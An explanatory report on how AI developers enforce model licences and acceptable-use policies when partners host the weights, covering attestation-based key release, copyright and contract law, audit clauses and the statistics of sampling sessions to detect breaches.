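# Contractual audit rights and attestation-based key release as ways to enforce AI model licences

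## The licensed model on a partner's machines

A model licence is an agreement that lets an organisation (the licensee, or partner) use an AI developer's trained model on conditions set out in the agreement. Many of those conditions are usually in an acceptable-use policy, the developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses, which the licence makes binding. When the developer (the licensor) operates the computers that run the model, it can monitor for breaches and cut off offenders itself. It loses much of that control when the partner runs the model on its own machines, whether for its staff or its customers.

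The partner receives files containing the model's weights, a very long list of numbers fixed during training. Anyone with a readable copy can run, duplicate or retrain the model without permission. A licensor that lets these files leave its premises can enforce the policy in two broad ways, which it can combine. It can rely on a contract that gives it the right to audit the partner, terminate the agreement and claim damages. It can also encrypt the weights and have a service release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software.

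Until recently, customers could hardly ever run the strongest proprietary models on their own machines. In 2025 TechTarget, a technology news site, reported that Google's Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model available on customers' premises, and that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models. By December 2026 models from both were becoming available inside customers' data centres through AI Factories, a product of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The intended buyers are organisations with strict rules about where their data may go.

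### Four ways of supplying a model

Three powers matter for enforcement: seeing users' prompts and the model's outputs, changing the software that runs the model, and switching the model off. Who holds these powers depends largely on whose machines run the model.

| Way of supply | Who can see prompts | Who can change the software | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
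| Cloud reseller | Reseller, for some models | Reseller, using model versions from the developer | Reseller; the developer only by way of the reseller |
| Partner's data centre | Partner | Partner, unless the licensor keeps control of the software | Partner; also the licensor, if the machine needs its regular approval |
| Network cut off from the internet | Partner | Partner, which must let any update in | Partner |

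The first row covers a chatbot website, or an interface that other companies' programs call over the internet. A team at the developer can monitor this traffic and block an output as the model produces it.

A cloud reseller sits between the model's developer and the customer. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that sells access to many developers' models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot access. The developer's rules still apply, but AWS enforces them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic receives none of this material. A customer that has set its account to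 keep nothing gets an error when it calls these models, unless AWS has approved an exemption. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

These arrangements can change quickly. Under an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers had to choose a setting that let AWS share their data with the developer before they could use certain models. AWS now calls that setting legacy and shares no data under it.

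In the third arrangement, the partner owns the hardware but not necessarily the software. Google offers Gemini this way. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains a Google-certified server, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. Prompts stay on the customer's own network. The certified machine is a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, and a Google technician must visit to install the model. If the server then loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the protected virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact resumes. Google describes this as a security check. Presumably Google could also use it to shut off the model by declining to renew contact. A partner that received a readable copy of the weights would be under no such constraint and would hold all three powers alone.

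AI Factories falls somewhere between a reseller and a partner's data centre. The machines are in the customer's building, but the customer accesses the models through Bedrock, which AWS manages.

Some customers run models on networks with no internet connection, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Google sells one such system that it has "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Claude runs on classified US military networks. An Anthropic executive declared in court in March 2026 that the company can neither read prompts on those networks nor shut the model down, and can update it only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider (AI News, *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it has, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. Some "air-gapped"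 systems may also not be fully cut off. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a remote shutdown because their systems depend so heavily on American cloud companies.

### The basic terms

An audit right is a contractual right to examine a partner's records, systems or premises and check compliance. It relies on people to ask for access, visit, read logs and draw a conclusion.

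The technical route addresses a weakness in ordinary encryption, which protects data on a disk and data crossing a network but leaves data unencrypted in memory while a processor works on them. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how this gap affects customers' prompts. The same gap exposes a licensor's weights on a partner's server, because a model must be readable to run and whoever administers the server can ordinarily access its memory.

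A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operator should be unable to read or alter. A distant licensor can't tell from this protection alone that the environment exists or what is running inside it, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software and settings the machine has loaded. The attestation identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded code or settings. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone changes even one character of what was loaded. Someone then compares the measurement with a reference value, a measurement that the licensor or another authority approved in advance.

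Key release joins these parts together. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key service hands over the decryption key only after the attestation passes.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors concerned, publishes a design of this kind for running proprietary models on customers' premises, and compares it with two older options. Serving a model over the internet protects the developer's weights but requires customers to share their data, while publishing the weights lets customers keep their data private but gives the weights away. NVIDIA's design keeps the weights secret from the customer and the inputs and outputs secret from the model provider. That privacy is the main attraction for most buyers, but it is a drawback for a licensor with an acceptable-use policy to enforce, because the licensor cannot see what the partner does with the model.

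### Preventing, detecting and penalising

A measure can enforce a licence in three ways. It can prevent a breach, as encryption does by making the weights useless without the key. It can detect a breach, as AWS tries to do by screening traffic on Bedrock. Or it can impose consequences after a breach, such as damages or loss of the licence.

Penalties depend on detection. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a partner would gain $2 million from a breach and puts the chance of discovery at one in ten. On a purely financial view the breach pays unless the penalty exceeds $20 million. If better audits raise the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty of just over $4 million is enough. In general a breach pays when

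gain > (probability of discovery) × (loss if discovered).

The formula is crude because it leaves out reputation and assumes that the licensor can collect. But it does explain why a large sum written into a contract may deter nobody if the licensor cannot detect a breach.

Much of prevention's appeal is that it avoids this calculation. However, it covers less, because it works only on what a machine can check beforehand. It can also fail without anyone noticing, because a partner that has extracted a readable copy of the weights never needs to request a key again. Some measures serve more than one purpose. For example, a licensor that suspends a partner's access both punishes the breach and stops it from continuing.

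### An invented licence with five rules

The following example is invented. A telecoms company licenses a model from its developer, installs it in its own data centre and sells access to government customers. The licence contains five rules:

1. The company must run only the approved build of the software, including its safety classifier (a program that screens prompts or outputs for forbidden content).
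2. It must run the model only on 64 named servers.
3. It must give no access to barred customers.
4. It must not use the model, or let customers use it, for mass surveillance.
5. It must not train a competing model on the outputs.

The company is fictional, but deals of this type exist. Bell Canada (2025) announced that it would offer models from the Canadian developer Cohere to government and business customers through Bell AI Fabric, a service that includes its own data centres. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI was among the early users of on-premises Gemini, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Telecoms operators already have data centres and national networks, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that they are often NVIDIA's natural partners when a country wants AI computing under domestic control.

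The rules resemble ones now in force. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November.

Anthropic forbids users to give anyone access in violation of its list of supported regions, or to give access to a person or entity it has previously banned. OpenAI requires a company to obtain its review and approval before letting third parties reach OpenAI's models directly through the company's platform. A company that only builds a model into an application doesn't need this approval, but a telecoms company selling plain access to an OpenAI model would seem to need it.

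The surveillance rules are longer and harder to apply. Anthropic prohibits using location, biometrics, communications or associations to track people without their consent, and it specifically names facial recognition and predictive policing. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud screening on a bank account, and aggregated or anonymised analysis, provided neither serves a prohibited purpose. Two customers could therefore send nearly identical prompts about nearly identical records, and only one of them would be in breach. OpenAI bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and requires approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. Anthropic may agree tailored restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, so a telecoms company with government customers should expect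 to negotiate the wording of rule 4.

Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone uses outputs to train an AI model, competing or not. OpenAI's ban covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services", which makes the trainer's intention part of the test. But it goes further than rule 5 because it also covers using OpenAI's models to score, label or filter training data, and it applies even when somebody else trains the resulting model.

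Rules 1 and 2 have weaker counterparts. Both developers forbid users to circumvent safeguards, which overlaps with rule 1, but neither policy limits a customer to particular servers. Such a limit would be pointless on a developer's own service, because the developer chooses the servers.

The enforcement powers in the two policies reflect the same setting. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". OpenAI warns of lost access or "other penalties", and reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Apart from the warnings and the unspecified penalties, these are powers over access, and they take effect at once only if the developer, or a reseller acting for it, controls the machines. They would be of little use on their own against the invented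 telecoms company, because the licensor cannot throttle a server it does not operate and neither policy includes a right to inspect one. The licensor would have to obtain both powers another way, by writing them into the licence or by keeping control of the key.

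## What a licence term binds a partner to

In American legal terms, a rule in a licence can be a condition, which limits the permission the licensor gives, or a covenant, which is simply a promise the partner makes in return for that permission. A partner that breaks a condition is acting without permission, so the licensor may be able to sue for copyright infringement. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. Most of the law in this area is American so far, and courts applying another country's law might treat a licence differently.

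Licensors usually prefer an infringement claim to a contract claim. It can lead to an injunction, seizure of copies and an award of the infringer's profits, and they can bring it against people who never signed the licence.

### Conditions and covenants in two software cases

Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for model railways. Anyone could copy, change and distribute it "provided that" they met certain terms, such as marking their changes. Jacobsen accused Matthew Katzer and the company Kamind of putting parts of the software into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of the changes. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

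In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court and held that the licence's terms were conditions, not just covenants. It relied on the licence's use of the word "conditions" for its terms and of "provided that", which normally creates a condition under California law. It sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction. The distinction mattered because both sides had conceded that there might be no way to calculate contract damages for software that Jacobsen gave away.

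Wording alone is not enough, however. Blizzard, the publisher of the online game World of Warcraft, banned bots, which are programs that play on a user's behalf. A company called MDY sold one. A computer has to copy the game into its memory to run it, so on Blizzard's theory a player who used a bot was copying the game without permission. The trial court accepted this, but the appeals court for the western states rejected it in the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Nothing in Blizzard's terms made the licence depend on obeying the ban, so the ban was a covenant. The court added that breaking even a clear condition infringes copyright only if the breach has a "nexus" with a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. (It treated failure to pay as a special case.)

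The Ninth Circuit used an example from an earlier decision, in which someone has a licence to make one copy of a book on the condition that they don't read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. Without this limit, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement.

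A server also copies a model's weights into memory whenever it runs the model, so the same reasoning applies to the invented telecoms company. If the company installs the model on a 65th server, in breach of rule 2, it makes a copy that the licence does not allow, which is the sort of act copyright covers. Using the model for mass surveillance, in breach of rule 4, is more like running a bot, because it involves no more copying than ordinary use. The licensor would probably have only a contract claim, however carefully it worded the rule. Whether a breach of rule 3 infringes copyright depends on what the barred customer receives. Handing over the weights would be distribution, but answering the customer's queries over a network probably would not.

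### Whether copyright covers weights at all

Jacobsen and Blizzard held copyright in their software, but a model developer may hold none in its weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025) base their case against use restrictions on this point in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

American copyright law requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the model's individual weights. The US Copyright Office has refused to register several images that people made by prompting an AI system, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning would exclude weights. They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and a set of weights is in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

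They distinguish weights from compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers but which copyright does protect. They argue that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

A developer could instead try to claim copyright in the training data or in the code that runs the model. The claim to training data is weak, because developers own little of it and collecting whatever is available online takes too little creative judgement. The claim to the code is stronger. Henderson and Lemley accept that copyright probably covers it, but point out that users can generally run the weights with other software. That objection is weaker under rule 1 of the telecoms licence. If the company can run the model only in the licensor's approved build, copyright in the build gives the licensor some hold over the company, at least until someone writes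 a compatible replacement.

*Shadow Derivatives*, a later essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, agrees that weights fall outside copyright. It finds support in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where a judge called training a model on copyrighted books "exceedingly transformative". But that case was about whether Anthropic could lawfully train on the books, so it is only indirect evidence about rights in the resulting weights.

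### When copyright law overrides a contract

A licensor without copyright would naturally rely on its contract. But US contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, some state-law claims. Henderson and Lemley describe two ways this can happen.

The Copyright Act expressly bars state-law claims equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether a claim has some extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that an ordinary contract passes this test because it binds only its two parties, while a copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision, but the appeals court that covers New York has not. Genius, a website where fans transcribe lyrics to songs it does not own, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. That court held in 2022 that copyright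 law displaced the contract claim because the claim was an attempt to control copying.

A court can also reject a claim because it would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Judge William Alsup did so in California in 2024, after the social network X sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling the data. X did not own its users' posts. Alsup reasoned that enforcing X's terms would give X a private copyright system over material that Congress had left open, and would remove the public's right to make fair use of it.

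Copyright law can defeat a contract about something that copyright does not protect, because Congress left facts, ideas and methods free on purpose and private contracts should not be able to restrict them. This step in the argument is delicate because it requires weights to be outside copyright's protection but still within its general subject matter. One appeals court has held that claims over mere ideas fall outside that subject matter and so escape pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley think that decision was wrong, but they acknowledge that no court has directly decided whether machine-generated text falls within the area where pre-emption applies.

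A ban on training competing models, like rule 5, is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it restricts copying of material that the developer does not own and also shuts out rivals. Rule 4, a ban on surveillance, is less vulnerable because it concerns privacy, and Alsup indicated that he would leave state privacy laws alone. Even so, Henderson and Lemley warn that terms on responsible use could face serious challenges if other courts adopt his approach.

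When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. Developers had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, but Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. Developers may have avoided suing partly for strategic reasons. They scrape other companies' websites, so winning against a user could strengthen similar claims against them, while losing could undermine everyone's terms, including their own. Anthropic has since accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms to improve rival models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

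### Signed contracts and trade secrets

Much of this criticism concerns standard terms that a developer imposes on millions of users. The telecoms company signs a negotiated agreement and pays for it, which both help the licensor. Alsup stressed that he was not dealing with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Courts are also less likely to find a contract pre-empted if it includes a promise to pay. Henderson and Lemley suggest that if courts narrow the *ProCD* rule, they might keep it for traditional signed contracts.

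*Shadow Derivatives* argues that large customers rarely negotiate these terms: they bargain over price, service levels and indemnities, and accept the vendor's standard use restrictions. It concludes that courts should look harder at terms that give a vendor exclusive control over what an AI system learns, but should not strike such contracts down wholesale. A telecoms company could use this argument against rule 5. It would be less useful against rule 4, which does not concern who benefits from the system's learning. The essay is also about AI that a vendor runs as a service, whereas a partner that will host the model itself has more to negotiate about.

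Trade-secret law gives the licensor a claim that doesn't depend on copyright. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights could qualify if the licensor discloses them to one partner under a duty of confidence, but not if anyone can download them. Trade-secret law has mostly avoided pre-emption, partly because it allows competitors to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully.

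This protection is most useful against a leak. If the telecoms company passed the weights to an outsider, the licensor could sue the company and possibly the outsider too. It is much less useful for enforcing rule 4, because the company can carry out surveillance without revealing the weights to anyone. The licensor could argue that a forbidden use is a misuse of the secret, but it would need the licence to show that the use was forbidden.

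A dispute between two legal-technology companies shows how a case based on contract and secrecy can develop. Fastcase licensed its legal database to Alexi, a Canadian company. The licence covers data, not a model, but like the telecoms licence it is between two businesses and restricts what one of them may do. In November 2025 Fastcase sued for breach of contract, trademark infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets, according to LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025).

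*Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, reports that Alexi's data licence from Fastcase barred it from using the data in ways inconsistent with a defined purpose, and from selling, publishing or distributing any of it. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the database to train and run a commercial AI research product, and gave that product's users direct access to the cases. Alexi maintains that the agreement allowed it to use its AI models to write legal research memos. Its chief executive told LawNext that the lawsuit rests on a misunderstanding of the original licence.

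According to Proskauer, Fastcase terminated the licence before it sued, and in December Alexi asked the court to preserve its access while the case continued. Alexi had countersued by late January 2026 (Lidgett, 2026, *AI Firm Countersues Legal Publisher For Breach Of Contract*). A signed contract between two businesses may well survive pre-emption, but the parties can still disagree about what it allows, as Fastcase and Alexi did.

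### Customers who never signed

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. In the telecoms example, the developer has a contract with the company but none with a government ministry that buys access from the company. If the ministry uses the model for mass surveillance, the developer generally can't sue the ministry for breach of contract.

The company can still be responsible for how its customers use the model. Rule 4 forbids it to "let customers" use the model for mass surveillance, but a company that knew nothing about the ministry's project could argue that it had not "let" anything happen. The developer would be safer with a promise that no customer will use the model this way, which would make the company liable whether it knew or not. The company would probably resist that wording or want a lower price in return.

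Many licensors also use a flow-down clause, which obliges the partner to put the same rules into its own customers' contracts. Blizzard's licence contained a simple version, which let a player transfer the game only to someone who accepted Blizzard's terms. Jacobsen's licence had to accompany every copy of the software for a similar reason. According to Stanford CIS (2008), a law school centre that took part in the case, the court recognised that licensors have a legitimate interest in making the agreement accompany the work.

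Under a flow-down clause, the ministry promises the telecoms company that it will obey the rules, but the company may not want to sue a valuable customer. To enforce the rules itself, the developer needs either a right to do so in the customer's contract or a separate agreement with the customer. The terms may also fail to reach later users, for instance if the ministry shares its access with a police force without passing them on. This happens often with openly published models. Henderson and Lemley describe people uploading copies with the licence changed or missing, so that the next user has not agreed to the original terms. A telecoms company that keeps the weights on its own servers can avoid this problem by refusing access to anyone who has not accepted the terms.

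Sometimes a licensor can sue an outsider for interfering with its contracts. Blizzard brought such a claim against MDY for helping players break their agreements. It won at first, but the appeals court sent the claim back for trial, according to Midpage's case summary, *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment*. Such a claim might work against a business that sold tools for evading a model licence. It is a doubtful basis for suing ordinary customers, and Henderson and Lemley note that courts have rejected interference claims in disputes over scraping.

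Rule 3 largely avoids the privity problem. The company decides whom it serves, so if it serves a barred customer it breaks its own promise, whatever the customer agreed to. The rule is harder to apply when a barred firm buys access through an intermediary, such as a subsidiary or a local reseller, because the developer and the company may disagree about whether the company gave the firm access. The licence should settle this in advance and state how quickly the company must cut off a customer that the developer adds to the barred list.

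The legal risk also depends on why a customer is barred. Barring sanctioned organisations and past abusers should cause little trouble, but barring the developer's competitors would be riskier, because courts applying competition law are more suspicious of terms that exclude rivals.

### What counts as surveillance

The company can check a customer's name against a list, but deciding whether the customer is engaged in "mass surveillance" is much harder. If a police force uses the model to search two million number-plate records for one stolen car, the company could argue that the police were looking for a single vehicle. The developer could reply that the police had also searched the movements of every other driver in the records.

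Developers differ on which surveillance they ban. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and found five that banned surveillance to some extent. Google's policy banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", while that of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, specifically banned "military surveillance". The search for the stolen car might break Google's rule, since nobody had consented, but it would not break a ban limited to the military. Both policies may have changed since then.

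A vague term is weaker in court. The partner can defend any reasonable reading of it, and Henderson and Lemley expect judges to examine vague restrictions more sceptically than specific ones. Proskauer, commenting on the Fastcase case, warns that vague terms lead to uncertainty and lawsuits. Courts also prefer to read unclear terms as covenants, so a vague term is less likely to count as a condition.

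The developer could write a more precise rule, such as one forbidding analysis of the location, communications or biometric records of more than 1,000 people without their consent, unless a court order names the person sought. An auditor could apply that test, but it would forbid some harmless traffic studies and permit the tracking of 900 dissidents. The developer could instead require its written approval before any police or intelligence use, as OpenAI's public policy does for intelligence purposes. The parties then don't have to agree on what surveillance means, because the partner is in breach if it serves a police force without an approval on file. But the developer has to judge each request, often with little information beyond what the customer provides.

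### How common these rules are, and who checks them

Use restrictions are widespread. Of the 30 developers that Klyman reviewed, 12 openly released the weights of their main models and 18 did not. Developers set out their rules in a separate policy, the model's licence or the general terms of service. Klyman focused on developers that had such policies, and many others had none, so the review can't be used to estimate the share of all developers that had them.

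Klyman found much less information about enforcement. He drew on a 2023 Stanford survey of ten leading developers, all of which published their permitted and prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Practice has changed since then. AWS, for example, now describes how it screens traffic on Bedrock. Klyman also thought that the rules could do some good without enforcement, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy.

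Private licences are harder to study. Developers often sign custom contracts with the companies that distribute their models, and Klyman found it unclear how far these contracts change the developers' public policies. A weapons manufacturer or a telecoms company with government customers, for instance, might negotiate permission for something the policy prohibits, while regulators and the public assume the prohibition still applies.

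In the largest count, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) analysed the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also studied more than 300 licences that people had made with a tool the researchers built for generating customised AI licences. They found that developers were increasingly adopting licences with use restrictions and settling on similar combinations of clauses. The people who made the 300 licences had sought out a tool for writing such terms, so these licences are better evidence of which restrictions those people choose than of how many developers want any. Neither set of data shows whether users obey the terms, and McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking adherence are urgently needed.

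## Audit and inspection: how a licensor finds a breach

When a model runs on a partner's machines, the licensor usually has to ask the partner for evidence of a breach. An audit clause specifies what the licensor may ask for, how often, and what happens if the partner refuses.

### What goes into an audit clause

Meta's audit clause for the Llama API, the service through which other companies' programs call its Llama models, is two sentences long. The first, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Audit Rights* (2026), requires users to give Meta information on request about their app, their data and security practices, and the data they have received from Meta. The second reads, "We may audit your compliance with this Agreement." The clause has no terms on notice, frequency, cost or who carries out the audit. This brevity suits Meta unless a customer objects, since the customer could argue that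 the clause covers documents but not a visit to its premises, and the wording would not settle the dispute.

*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, which Bridge, Costales and colleagues wrote for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, contains a fuller model clause. It covers the reverse situation, in which a customer audits its AI provider. The parts are much the same, though, and the telecoms company in the invented licence would probably resist an audit for the same reasons a provider would.

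The first part is scope. The toolkit's clause entitles the auditor to information "reasonably necessary" to verify compliance with the agreement's security terms, interviews with relevant staff, and copies of recent security reports. The telecoms licence would need a more specific list: server inventories and software versions for rules 1 and 2, customer contracts and invoices for rule 3, samples of prompts and outputs for rule 4, and records of any model training for rule 5. If the licence doesn't mention prompts, the company can argue that they are its customers' confidential data and that the agreement never covered them.

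The toolkit's clause allows at most one audit in twelve months, during business hours and with reasonable notice. It allows extra audits after a security incident or when a regulator requires one, and a licensor would also want them after a credible report of a breach. Notice gives the partner time to prepare. If the telecoms company had put the model on a 65th server, it could wipe that server before the auditor arrived. The licence can require the company to preserve all records once it receives notice, but a company that is hiding a server may ignore that duty too.

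A look-back period sets how far back the auditor may look. The toolkit's clause has none. Even a long period is little help if the records have been deleted. If the company deletes prompts after 30 days and the auditor comes once a year, the auditor can read only about 8% of the year's traffic. A look-back period therefore needs a matching duty to keep records, but the company must then hold a large store of sensitive material that it might prefer to delete.

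Confidentiality affects the choice of auditor. The developer may sell directly to the same ministries as the telecoms company, so the company will not want the developer's staff reading its contracts. Bridge and colleagues list two common compromises: an independent auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, and a shared assessor who acts for several customers at once. An independent auditor could read everything and report only the breaches, but the developer would then depend on the auditor's judgement of what counts as mass surveillance.

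The toolkit's clause also leaves open who pays for an audit and what happens if the licensee refuses one. In software licensing, the vendor often pays unless the audit finds a shortfall above an agreed threshold. That works for counting installations, but it suits rule 4 poorly, because a single surveillance project may be a serious breach however small its share of the traffic. If the contract sets no consequence for refusal, the licensor may have to sue for access while the records age. A stronger clause makes refusal, or delay beyond a fixed number of days, itself a breach that allows the licensor to suspend or terminate the licence.

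### Four ways of checking

| Method | What the licensor learns | Where it helps in the telecoms licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records review | What the logs, contracts and invoices show | Rules 3, 4 and 5 | The partner creates and keeps the records |
| Site inspection | Which machines and software are present that day | Rules 1 and 2 | The partner can prepare, or use machines elsewhere |
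| Self-certification | What a senior officer is willing to sign | All five rules, weakly | The officer may be dishonest or uninformed |
| Third-party report | Whether an outside auditor found the partner's controls working | Access controls and logging | The report may not cover the licence's rules |

Self-certification is the cheapest way to check compliance. The toolkit uses it for deleted data, requiring an authorised officer of the provider to certify in writing, on request, what the provider deleted and when. This has some value because it makes a named person responsible, and a false certificate is a clear-cut wrong. However, an officer who doesn't know about a ministry's surveillance project can honestly certify that none exists.

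The usual third-party report is a SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent accountant tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Bridge and colleagues accept such reports for routine compliance but warn that they may not cover risks specific to AI. For example, a clean report might show that only authorised staff can log in to the model's servers, but not what those staff ask the model to do.

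Site inspection is the best of the four for rule 2 but the hardest to obtain. Bridge and colleagues note that providers strongly resist visits because they worry about competitors, liability to third parties and disruption to their work. They expect providers to offer summary reports instead of audit rights.

### How often software vendors audit, and what it costs

Business software offers the most evidence on audits in practice. In Flexera's *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), a survey of organisations that manage large amounts of software, 48% had been audited in the past year. Microsoft was the most active auditor, having audited 64% of respondents within three years, compared with 38% each for SAP and Oracle.

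Flexera reports that 16% of respondents estimated that audits had cost them $100,000 or less over three years, while about 10% estimated more than $5 million. Roughly equal shares gave figures above and below $1 million, so the median estimate was close to that amount.

Business Wire's *The Rising Cost of Software Compliance* (2025) describes an earlier survey that found more audits and a steeper trend. 62% of respondents reported an audit by a major vendor in the past year, up from 40% in 2023, and the share with audit liabilities above $1 million had risen from 10% to nearly 32%. Flexera, by contrast, found that the share spending over $1 million had stayed flat across its last three reports. The surveys may have reached different kinds of company, so it is hard to say whether audits are becoming more expensive.

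Both surveys asked customers, and neither measures what vendors recover. "Spending on audits" may include consultants and staff time as well as payments to the vendor. The liabilities in the earlier survey are probably a closer guide to recoveries. Flexera sells tools for managing software licences, so it benefits if companies worry about audits.

The figures show that large companies are used to audits, and a telecoms company could hardly call an audit clause unusual. But an ordinary software audit mostly compares the number of installations or users with the number the customer paid for, which resembles rule 2 much more than rule 4. The incentives also differ. A software vendor can recover unpaid fees through an audit, whereas an AI developer that discovers mass surveillance may gain nothing and lose a customer.

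### How many sessions an auditor must read

To check rule 4, an auditor would probably read a random sample of sessions, each one a conversation between a user and the model. Suppose that a share *v* of all sessions breaks the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 1 − *v*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

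P = 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ.

If one session in 1,000 breaks the rule, reading 1,000 sessions gives about a 63% chance of finding a breach, and reading 3,000 gives about 95%. In general, an auditor needs to read about 3/*v* sessions for a 95% chance, where *v* is the fraction of sessions that break the rule. At two minutes each, 3,000 sessions take 100 hours, which is feasible. If breaches are ten times rarer, the same confidence takes 1,000 hours.

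A clean sample doesn't rule out a large number of breaches. If the telecoms company handles 10 million sessions a year and the auditor finds no forbidden ones in a sample of 3,000, the rest could still easily include several thousand.

An auditor can read far fewer sessions by sampling only the customer under suspicion. Suppose a ministry uses the model for surveillance in 200 of those 10 million sessions. An auditor sampling from all the traffic would have to read about 150,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding one of the 200. If the ministry accounts for 100,000 sessions, an auditor sampling only the ministry's traffic would have to read about 1,500. The developer should therefore ask for the right to choose which customers' sessions the auditor reads.

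The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach they read. If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of the forbidden sessions, *v* becomes *rv*. With *r* at one half, reading 3,000 sessions gives a 78% chance of finding a breach instead of 95%. One half may be too high for rule 4, because a surveillance request can look just like a permitted one.

These chances apply only if an audit takes place. A developer that audits every other year instead of every year halves its yearly chance of finding a breach, which doubles the penalty needed to make a breach unprofitable.

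### Logs that leave sessions out

Sampling works only if the auditor draws from all the sessions. If the telecoms company decides which sessions to log, *v* in the formula becomes the share of forbidden sessions in the log, not in the traffic. A company that leaves out every forbidden session brings that share to zero, and the chance of finding a breach is then 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero however many sessions the auditor reads. Even if the company carelessly logs one in 20 of the forbidden sessions, along with all the permitted ones, an auditor who reads 3,000 logged sessions has only about a 14% chance of finding a breach.

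Logs can be incomplete for innocent reasons too. The company might offer a no-logging option to customers with strict privacy rules, and those might be the customers the developer most wants to check.

An auditor can compare the log with records made for other purposes, such as invoices, network traffic or processor time. If the company billed a ministry for 100,000 sessions but the log contains only 60,000, the auditor can ask it to explain the difference. This comparison will not reveal small omissions, because removing one session in 1,000 changes the total by 0.1%, which is probably less than the ordinary mismatch between two record systems. Numbering the sessions in order would reveal entries deleted later, but not sessions that a program skipped before assigning a number. To guard against skipped sessions, the developer needs some control over the software that writes the log, for example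 through protected hardware that attests to the logging program.

### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out whether the Israeli Ministry of Defense was using its technology for mass surveillance. It sold the ministry cloud storage and AI services, including translation, through its cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft ran the servers, so it started with far more information than the developer in the telecoms example would have.

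*Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (AP, 2025) recounts the news agency's February report that the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what happened on the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied, and that its reviews covered neither.

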